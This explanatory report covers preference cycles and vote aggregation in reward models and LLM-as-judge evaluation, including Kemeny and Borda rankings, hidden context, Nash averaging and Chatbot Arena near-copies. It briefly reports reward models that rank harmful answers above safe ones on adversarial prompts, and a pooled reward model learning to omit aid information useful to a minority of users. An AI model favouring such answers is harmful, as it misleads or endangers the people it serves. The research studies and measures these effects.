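The calculation also assumes that each pair goes to a random sample of the same population. If different kinds of people judge different pairs, the pooled data can contain a strong cycle even though everyone is consistent.

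### Noisy reports or different values

If every annotator is consistent but the majorities still cycle, whether the cycle is an error depends on what the annotators are expressing with their votes.

Condorcet treated votes as attempts to find the right answer. In the version that Young formalised in 1988, there is one true ranking, and each vote on a pair is correct with the same probability p, which is above one half. Votes are independent of each other. The true ranking contains no cycle, so a majority cycle must be due to error. The probability of the votes, if a ranking R is the true one, is

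p^(number of votes that agree with R) × (1 − p)^(number of votes that disagree with R)

The votes are therefore most probable under the Kemeny ranking, the one that agrees with the most votes. Among the 100 annotators, ABC agrees with 75 + 75 + 35 = 185 votes, BCA and CAB with 165 each, and the other three rankings with fewer. If p is 0.6, the votes are about 3,300 times as probable under ABC as under BCA or CAB. When three options form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking goes against only the narrowest majority, which here is the one for C over A.

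On the other reading, annotators want different things and there is no true ranking to recover. The cycle then accurately describes what majorities prefer, and collecting more votes would only measure it more precisely. The Kemeny ranking can still serve as a compromise because, as Risse (2005) points out in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, it has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' own rankings. But on this reading it is one of several reasonable compromises and doesn't estimate anything.

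Condorcet's reading suits tasks with a correct answer, such as judging whether a calculation is right or whether an image contains the words requested in the prompt, while the second reading suits questions of humour, political tone or visual taste. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average rank correlation between designers was 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly and 0.10 for colour harmony.

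Many tasks involve both factual disagreement and differences in taste. Two annotators who disagree about which answer is more helpful may disagree about the facts, or one of them may prefer shorter answers. Detailed guidelines move a task towards Condorcet's reading, because the developer counts a vote that departs from them as an error, even if the annotator sincerely dislikes the guidelines.

Asking annotators the same question twice can help decide between the readings. If all disagreement is independent noise, people should contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. With an error rate of 25%, both would happen 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). If annotators contradict each other that often but themselves only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement is stable. The disagreement might still be about facts, because people can hold a mistaken belief consistently. Either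 way, the votes would violate Young's assumption of independent errors, and the 3,300 figure would greatly overstate the evidence for ABC.

### Discarding the cyclic component is a voting rule

A third way to handle the pooled votes is projection, which discards their cyclic component. When the data cover every pair equally, projection ranks the options by their Borda count. An analyst who uses it on such data has therefore chosen the Borda count over other voting rules, such as Kemeny's, perhaps without realising it.

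The choice can matter even when there is no cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give an example in which 60% of voters rank the options ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The vote between B and C is unanimous, so the table measures strength as the choice rate minus one half.

| Pair | Share choosing the first option | Observed strength | Consistent component | Cyclic component |
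|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| C over A | 40% | −0.10 | −0.27 | 0.17 |

The projection scores A at 0.07, B at 0.13 and C at −0.20, so B ranks first. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B first and implies that about 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of voters rank A last. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that the minority, which places C between B and A, may prefer B to A more strongly than the majority prefers A to B.

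Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, develops this idea into a general argument. Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two, so it cannot reflect how strongly people feel. Maskin relaxes the condition to let the group's ranking also depend on how many options each voter places between the two. He proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this relaxed condition along with several other axioms that nearly all voting rules meet.

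But the number of options in between is a crude measure of strength of feeling. Suppose the 40% change their ranking from BCA to BAC. Nobody has changed their mind about whether they prefer A or B, but A's score rises to 0.20 while B's stays at 0.13, so A now wins. A University of Chicago primer on Condorcet voting states the opposing principle that voters' feelings about a third candidate should not affect a choice between two others.

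This dependence is awkward for language models, because the other options are whatever answers the developer's model happened to generate. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* analyses a reward that averages each answer's preference strength against answers drawn from a reference model, which is normally the model before preference training. Applied to the 60/40 example, this gives

score of A − score of B = 0.1 − 0.5 × (share of C among the reference model's answers)

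A therefore comes first if C makes up less than 20% of the reference model's answers, and B comes first if C makes up more, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

### Whether a balanced cycle is a tie

The mathematician Donald Saari is the best-known defender of removing cycles from pooled votes. His *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) develops a theory of why voting rules, including the Borda count and pairwise majorities, disagree. He starts with three voters who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option is first once, second once and last once, so the rankings favour none of them. Saari concludes that such a group should count as a tie, and that adding or removing it should not change the result.

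Pairwise majorities violate this principle. Suppose three voters rank the options BAC and two rank them ABC, so that B beats A by 3 to 2. Six more voters arrive, two with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Four of the six prefer A to B, so A now beats B by 6 to 5. A also beats C by 7 to 4, making A the overall winner. Under the Borda count, the six voters give each option six points, and B stays ahead of A by 14 to 13. Saari attributes the reversal to the pairwise totals, which don't record that each voter has a consistent ranking.

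Risse, defending the Kemeny ranking, accepts that combining pairwise majorities may fail to produce an order, but argues that Saari's objection applies only to that simple procedure. The Borda count measures how much support each option has across the voters' rankings, whereas the Kemeny method measures how much support each possible ranking has across the pairwise votes. By the Kemeny measure, the six new voters are not tied between A and B, because four of them prefer A. Risse concludes that neither side has an argument that should convince the other.

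That seems right when votes express different values. When they are noisy reports of a true ranking, which option is most likely to be best depends on the voters' accuracy, p. Risse notes that it is the Borda winner if p is close to one half. In the 60/40 example with 100 voters, and with all rankings equally likely beforehand, B is more likely than A to be best only if p is below about 50.5%. The votes suggest much greater accuracy, since the ranking ABC agrees with 73% of the pairwise votes. An analyst who discards the cyclic component as "noise" would therefore pick B even though A is more likely to be best under the noise model.

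The two rules can also disagree about a real cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports the margins in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The Kemeny ranking reverses Manigo's win over Hutchinson and puts Hutchinson first. Projecting the margins gives Resnick a total of 557 − 299 = 258 and Hutchinson 299 − 46 = 253, so Resnick comes first by five votes. Hutchinson was also the official winner, under instant-runoff voting.

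### Hidden context in reward models

Reward models pool annotators in the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the date, the labelling instructions and lapses of judgement. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. This holds whatever the hidden context is.

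They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and are slightly annoyed to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 unit and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But 80% of users vote against mentioning it, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out.

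If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be better on average, but the votes would be the same. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues could prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that Bradley–Terry gets the order right if individual deviations from the average benefit are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the benefit of the answer that mentions the grant varies far more between people than the benefit of ordinary advice.

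Researchers used a public dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. Annotators had judged half of the dataset's comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving the harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
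|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variance in scores when the model trained on helpfulness data and 77% when it trained on harmlessness data, but only 53% when it trained on both. The drop is a sign of hidden context that can be detected without labels. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their distributions lowered the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

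However, a wide distribution could come from two groups with opposite tastes or from individuals who keep changing their minds. Telling these apart still requires recording which annotator gave each answer and asking the same annotator the same question more than once.

A pooled reward model may also predict the preferences of people outside the pool poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested HPSv2.1, which was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. It matched the majority vote of their designer panel on only 54.3% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. A randomly chosen designer matches the panel's majority, which includes her own vote, about 74% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' judgements reached 61.1%. We can't attribute HPSv2.1's poor result entirely to differences between people, because it learned mainly from photo-style images, while the designers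 judged posters, logos and similar work.

### How likely majority cycles are in theory

Some researchers argue that cycles make reward models inadequate in principle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that no reward model can match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. It also proves that cycles are almost certain when there are many possible answers. The theorems assume that every annotator has a strict ranking, so all the cycles come from disagreement among annotators.

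The first result uses an assumption called impartial culture, in which each annotator's ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible orders. With n answers and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple argument shows why the probability rises so quickly. With three annotators, any given triangle has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. Sixty answers can be divided into 20 triangles that have no answers in common, and these are independent of each other. The chance that none of them is cyclic is (17/18)^20, or about 32%, so there is at least a 68% chance of a cycle. With 300 answers, the figure is at least 99.7%.

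The second result replaces impartial culture with the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the same formula holds, with constants that also depend on the limits and the number of annotators.

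These theorems are weaker evidence against reward models than they seem. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry equation, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A reward model would therefore fit the population perfectly, and the cycles arise only because a panel of annotators is a small sample from it. Under impartial culture, cycles persist in larger panels, but with very narrow majorities. With 10,000 annotators, a typical majority would be only about 50.4%.

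Populations with real cycles are a stronger reason for concern, because adding annotators wouldn't make those cycles disappear. When the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers are drawn at random, the paper finds that about 6% of the draws give a cycle. But real opinions aren't random draws, so the frequency of cycles in real populations has to be measured.

### How often majorities cycle in practice

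Elections provide the largest datasets. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Todd and Volić used ranked ballots to count how often there was a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Zhu and colleagues drew panels of five people from three existing datasets to compare with their designers.

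| Data | Typical number of voters | Measure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election surveys | 1,700 | Triples with a cycle | 0.06% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 71,000 | No Condorcet winner | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 5,100 | No Condorcet winner | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 48,000 | No Condorcet winner | 0% |
| Small online polls | 33 | No Condorcet winner | 26% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 5 | Cycle among four options | 6% |
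| AI-generated graphic designs | 5 | Cycle among four options | 6–15% |
| Types of sushi | 5 | Cycle among four options | 11% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 5 | Cycle among four options | 15% |
| Random rankings | 5 | Cycle among four options | 21% |

In the election surveys, 5 of 8,099 triples were cyclic, compared with about 9% expected under impartial culture. The only election without a Condorcet winner was Peru's presidential election of 2011, and its cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They attribute the rarity of cycles to ideology. If most people judge parties by their distance on a left-right scale, few will rank a centrist party last, and this is usually enough to prevent a cycle.

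The measures in the table are not equivalent. A Condorcet winner can be missing because of a tie rather than a cycle, and ties are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases in a collection that also includes sports results and city rankings. One option beat all the others in 86% of cases, and some option was at least unbeaten in another 8%. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. This rate was highest for city rankings, at about 35%.

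Cycle rates are higher in the annotation data than in elections, but much of the difference is probably due to small panels. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 47% of the pairs that designers compared ended in a 3–2 split, which one changed vote would reverse. Similarly, the cycles in 11% of five-person sushi panels are weak evidence about whether the combined preferences of all roughly 5,000 people in that dataset form a cycle. However, answers to an open-ended prompt don't line up on a left-right scale, so the near absence of cycles in elections may not carry over to them. Settling this would require datasets in which hundreds of people judge the same few answers.

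Even if majority cycles are rare, the projection can still contradict a majority preference, as it does in the 60/40 example. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of Borda winners in their surveys were also Condorcet winners. In nearly all the other elections, a Condorcet winner existed but the Borda count chose someone else.

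## Reading cycles in comparisons between AI models

Developers often compare AI models by having them play a game against each other or by asking a judge which of two answers is better. If the results form a cycle, the models may be good at different kinds of prompt, the judge may be biased, or there may be too few votes to tell. Games are the simplest case because the rules determine the winner, so a biased judge can't be the cause.

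### Cycles between game-playing agents

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) split the results of games between AI agents into consistent and cyclic components. One of their examples uses three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning; a version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and a rival program called Zen.

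| Pair | Observed win rate | Elo | Elo with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. The extended version gets all three right by giving each program two more numbers:

log-odds of A over B = (rating of A − rating of B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

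Here a₁ and a₂ are A's extra numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are B's. If we plot each program at these coordinates, the last term favours A over programs less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three points spaced evenly around a circle therefore behave like rock, paper and scissors.

The better fit is weak evidence for the extended model, because the extension adds as many as 16 parameters and the full data set has only 28 win rates among eight programs. But the cycle appears in the observed win rates regardless of the model, provided that the 60% comes from enough games.

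### Nash averaging

When results are cyclic, no program is the best choice against every opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose Nash averaging, which uses a game between two players. Each player chooses a program, or a random mix of programs, without knowing the other's choice, and each player's payoff is the expected log-odds that their program wins. The method finds a mix that no other mix beats on average, and picks the most even one if there are several. A program's score is its average log-odds against that mix. Voting theorists call the same kind of mix a maximal lottery when it is calculated from majority margins.

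The main advantage of Nash averaging is that adding copies of a program doesn't change the result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three have average log-odds of zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, because B beats both copies and A loses to both. Nash averaging splits C's one-third weight between the two copies, so all four programs still score zero.

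The disadvantage is that a tiny change in the data can have a large effect. Suppose A beats B and B beats C about 82% of the time, and C beats A 50.5% of the time. The mix is almost half A and half C, with less than 1% B, and all three score zero. If C instead beats A 49.5% of the time, the mix is entirely A and B's score falls to about −1.5. Even after 10,000 games between A and C, the standard error of C's win rate is half a percentage point, so chance could easily decide which result the analyst gets.

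Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 players of Atari video games, one of them a human baseline, with the 54 games weighted to be as hard as possible for the players. The human tied with the best AI agents, which the researchers took as a sign that the benchmark had too many games that suited AI. But all players in the equilibrium mix tie for first place by construction, so this result doesn't show that the human was as good overall. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports counter-intuitive results from Nash averaging. A user who knows which games matter to her can weight them accordingly instead.

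*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) extends the split to games between neural networks. Because a best agent may not exist, its training algorithms are designed to expand the range of strategies in a population of agents instead of searching for a single winner.

### Cycles and skill level

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are most common among players of middling skill, who correspond to the widest part of the top. On their account, the best players win whatever their opponent's style and the worst lose to nearly everyone, but players in between can have styles that beat some of their equals and lose to others.

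To test this, they generated about 1,000 agents per game by varying how far ahead the agents searched, and included some that tried to lose. They found the mix that no other mix beats, set its members aside as the top cluster, and repeated the process with the remaining agents. A large cluster means it takes many agents to cover each other's weaknesses. In nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Go on a tiny board, the largest clusters were at middling skill. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing with skill.

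*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both results depend partly on who is in the sample. A cluster can't contain more players than the sample has at that level, and online games usually have few very strong or very weak players.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy in the proof uses its early moves to signal its identity, then wins or loses according to a fixed list of which strategy beats which. No sensible player would do this, so the proof is little evidence of how often cycles arise in practice.

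### Why votes on answers are different

If Zen beats a version of AlphaGo 60% of the time over enough games, that result depends only on the two programs. A vote between two language models' answers also depends on the prompt and the judge. The models normally write their answers without seeing each other's, so neither can counter the other as scissors counters paper. Any cycle must therefore come from the mix of prompts, the variation in the answers or the way the judge compares them.

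Different kinds of prompt can produce a Condorcet cycle, just as different voters can. Suppose a third of prompts are about coding, a third about maths and a third about creative writing, and the models rank, from best to worst, ABC on coding, BCA on maths and CAB on writing. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. The cycle accurately summarises the votes, but each kind of prompt has a clear order. A user can avoid the problem by using A for coding, B for maths and C for writing.

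A cycle can also arise on a single prompt with a perfect judge, because a model's answers vary in quality. Suppose the three models produce answers with these scores, each equally likely:

- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

A's answer beats B's in five of the nine possible pairings, and B's beats C's and C's beats A's equally often. Each answer has a single score, and each model's scores average 5. If the user cares about average quality, she should be indifferent between the models, and the projection correctly gives them equal scores.

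A cycle between models therefore does not prove that any judge has cyclic preferences. To find out, a researcher has to show one judge three specific answers to the same prompt.

### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for non-transitive preferences in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo when the models were used to judge which of two answers is better. They used existing answers from 20 language models to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Each judge saw a pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer.

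The first analysis covered four sets of three models. The judge's preferences were "non-transitive" on about 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. But these figures treat any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The table also gives the shares without this rule, and nearly all of those violations are outright cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
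|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One far ahead, two similar | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The rule for ties makes a large difference because 14 of the 27 possible combinations of wins, losses and ties count as violations, and only two of the 14 are cycles. Some of the others are compatible with one score per answer. For example, if a judge prefers A to B 52% of the time and B to C 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that it prefers A to C 54% of the time. Under the rule, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, which counts as a violation. The rates without ties are a better measure of cycles, and they are far below the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

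Both judges date from 2023 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, which suggests that newer judges would produce fewer cycles. However, they tested models' preferences between outcomes, not their judgments of which answers were better.

### How much is due to answer position

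Averaging over both orders of the answers removes the cycles of a judge that always picks the first answer, but it leaves many preferences close to 50%. This is why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many violations under the rule for ties. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers changed which one it preferred in at least one of the three pairs.

GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to position. In the set of three similar models, it kept the same favourites in all three pairs, whichever answer came first, on 217 of the 805 instructions. Without the rule for ties, one of these 217 produced a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but is not the only cause. The comparison may overstate the bias's contribution, because answers of similar quality make both changed verdicts and cycles more likely.

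Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before giving its verdict provides better evidence for another cause. This raised the number of instructions with stable favourites from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47, possibly because the judge became nearly certain of each verdict. When its verdicts in the two orders conflicted, they would then average to almost exactly 50%, and tiny differences would decide the favourite.

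A judge can avoid cycles without being good, for example by always choosing the longer answer. Without the rule for ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo, even though the position of the answers affected nearly all its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that after averaging, other fixed habits, such as favouring longer answers, determined its preferences.

### From single instructions to whole models

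When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 1,140 possible sets of three models. When they used only one judgment per comparison, with the responses in random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle was absent when they used all four judgments, so it was probably due to noise or the order of the responses.

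There were no cycles between the models, but rankings still depended on the choice of baseline. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model. Using each of the 20 models as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models held the same place in all of them. Noise in comparisons between closely matched models can cause such changes. So can win rates that follow a clear order but aren't additive, meaning that A's margin over C doesn't equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

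Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After an adjustment for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. The number of model pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13, out of 190. The improvement may have little to do with inconsistency, since each model is now compared with 19 others instead of one, and the ranking uses far more data.

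### Filtering out cyclic judgments

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, regard cyclic judgments as low-quality data and remove them before training a smaller judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 language models. Whenever answers to a question formed a cycle, they ranked those answers by number of wins and deleted the judgments that disagreed with the ranking. They then trained the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the remaining 80% or so of the data.

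The reported share of answers that belonged to a cycle was 68% when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. This figure isn't comparable with the rates in the table above, because a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order of the answers, and such a tie can complete a cycle. Each question in the test had seven answers. If a judge ranked them consistently except for one tie between the best and the worst, all seven would count as cyclic.

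The filter reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5% on average. Deleting a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the reduction came from removing the cyclic judgments specifically. But a judge trained on more consistent data should give more consistent verdicts whether or not the deleted judgments were mistakes.

Agreement with human annotators is a better test, and it rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four questions out of roughly 650. Yu and colleagues report how random deletion affected consistency but not how it affected agreement with people, so it is unclear whether removing cycles caused even this small gain. The results do suggest that the filter did not reduce agreement.

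Their appendix describes a kind of cycle that isn't noise. One answer is the most rigorous, another the richest in content and a third the most vivid, and the judge, like the flat-hunter, prefers whichever of two answers is better on most of these criteria. Ranking the answers by wins removes the cycle, but it doesn't reveal how much each criterion should count.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

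Chatbot Arena provides a much larger set of votes, from human judges. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.8 million of them, covering 129 models. It tests an argument the economist Gérard Debreu made in 1960 about two recordings of the same piece of music.

The two recordings differ in only a few details, so a listener may choose the better one nearly every time. When she compares either recording with a different piece, her choice depends on taste and may be close to even. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit both patterns. If both recordings do about equally well against the other piece, they must have similar scores, and the model then predicts a nearly even split between them.

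Language models also come in families of near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry equation:

log-odds of A over B = k × (score of A − score of B)

The analysis set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relationship between models. It left out tied votes and was then repeated on a smaller set of votes from 2025.

| Relationship | k | 95% interval | k in 2025 votes |
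|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their untied votes, but their results against other models imply that it would win 60.3%. The 2025 estimates are less certain individually, but together they differ significantly from 1.

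This misfit has a clear structure, but it is not a cycle. Suppose the scores are 0.4 for a new version, 0 for the old version and −0.3 for an unrelated model. If the log-odds between the two versions are multiplied by k = 1.37, the new version beats the old one with log-odds of 0.55 instead of 0.4, or 63% of the time instead of 60%. The curl is therefore 0.15. But because the multiplier is positive, as in Bertrand and colleagues' model, the higher-scoring model is still preferred in every pair.

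Shared noise would produce this pattern. Suppose a voter's impression of each answer equals the model's score plus a random error. If two related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, their errors partly cancel when a voter compares them, and the better model wins more often. If the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors of two versions.

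Xing's limited-attention explanation predicts the opposite, that votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be closer to even. This also has some support, because voters declared a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of one model and 35% of those between unrelated models. But when voters did choose, they favoured the better version more strongly than Bradley–Terry predicts. Counting each tie as half a win for each model reduces the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

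### Testing for cycles on held-out votes

Bakshi and colleagues also tested whether more flexible statistical models could predict unseen votes. One was a general model that can represent cycles by giving each language model four more numbers. Another, from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), allows any two language models' performances to be correlated.

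The measure was log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. Plain Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had a loss of about 1.05 per vote. Adding six numbers for the family relationships lowered it by about 0.001, mostly through better predictions of ties. The flexible models lowered it by at most 0.0002 and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models missing from the training data.

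Even real effects change log loss only slightly. Correcting a predicted win rate from 50% to a true 52% lowers the loss by 0.0008, and an improvement of 0.0002 corresponds to changes of roughly one percentage point in the win rates. Such a small improvement is good evidence against strong, repeatable cycles between the models in these votes. It doesn't rule out cycles on particular kinds of prompt, which could cancel out when all prompts are pooled.

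Correcting for the near-copy effect barely changed the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8, and their rank correlation with the uncorrected scores was 0.9999. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the rest had little influence on the order.

The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Based on their scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of the 229 untied votes between them. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate such a win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents had an error of about 2.5 points, however many votes were used.

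The same paper tested four newer model judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on near-copies but not on cycles. The judges chose from menus of two or three answers, with positions balanced. Adding a near-copy of an answer took votes mainly from that answer. It raised the log-odds of the remaining option over the copied answer by 0.10 more than adding an unrelated answer of similar strength did. Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from pooling prompts, since related models tend to do well on the same prompts.

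### Checks on a cycle between models

An analyst who finds a cycle can start by showing the judge every pair in both orders. If position adds a constant to the log-odds in favour of the first answer, averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels that constant exactly. Recording the two results separately helps, because an average of 50% could mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge chose by position alone.

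Repeating the judgments shows how much of the cycle is random, but the analyst also needs enough different prompts. If each of three models beats the next 55% of the time, she needs about 260 independent votes per pair for an 80% chance of detecting the curl at the 5% level, assuming she chose the three models in advance. If she searched all 1,140 sets of three among 20 models, she would need about 800 votes per pair to allow for the number of tests. Asking one model judge about the same two answers 800 times doesn't give her 800 independent votes, because every verdict depends on the same answers and the same judge's biases.

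The next check is to divide the prompts by type and fit separate model scores for each type. If the cycle arises because the models are good at different types of prompt, it should disappear within each type. Broad topics may be too coarse, since coding prompts alone range from fixing a typo to designing a system. In Chatbot Arena, giving each model separate scores for 20 topics did not remove the near-copy effect.

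If several judges contributed votes, the analyst should separate them too. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) pools three judges, each with consistent preferences, and calculates a separate mix of models for each context. On RouterBench, a benchmark for language models, this was more accurate than using a single mix for all contexts or fitting Bradley–Terry scores that vary by context. Disagreement between the judges can produce a cycle even within one context, so dividing the prompts may not remove it.

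Held-out votes can be used to test whether a cycle helps predict results. If a fitted model with a cyclic term predicts the hidden votes better than one without it, the cycle repeats. Hiding all the votes for some pairs is a harder test, because the fitted model must predict how two AI models will compare using only results from other pairs. A cycle that is specific to the three AI models in it can pass the first test and fail the second. Such a cycle is a real feature of those comparisons, but it doesn't help predict the results for any other pair.

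## Deciding whether a stable cycle is a mistake

A person may repeat a cycle every time, even after the analyst has recorded everything she seems to care about, and still be making a mistake. Her choices alone can't settle whether she is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this claim. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the person wanted. This holds even if the analyst knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

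### Five explanations of the same choices

In the report's first example, the preference strengths were 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. An analyst can pick any scores for A, B and C and attribute the part of each strength that the scores don't explain to a bias in how the person chooses.

| Scores for A, B, C | Bias towards A over B | Bias towards B over C | Bias towards C over A |
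|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 (projection) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0, 0, −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| −0.6, 0.8, −0.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, −0.8, 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Every row reproduces the choices exactly, and the last row's ranking is the reverse of the first's. The biases always add up to the curl of 2.4. The analyst could also assume no bias and conclude that the person's objective assigns a value to each pair of options rather than to each option.

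The projection has the smallest sum of squared biases. If the analyst added up the biases without squaring them, all five rows would tie. Squaring favours explanations that spread the error evenly, which is reasonable if the person is slightly off on every pair but wrong if she misjudges only one.

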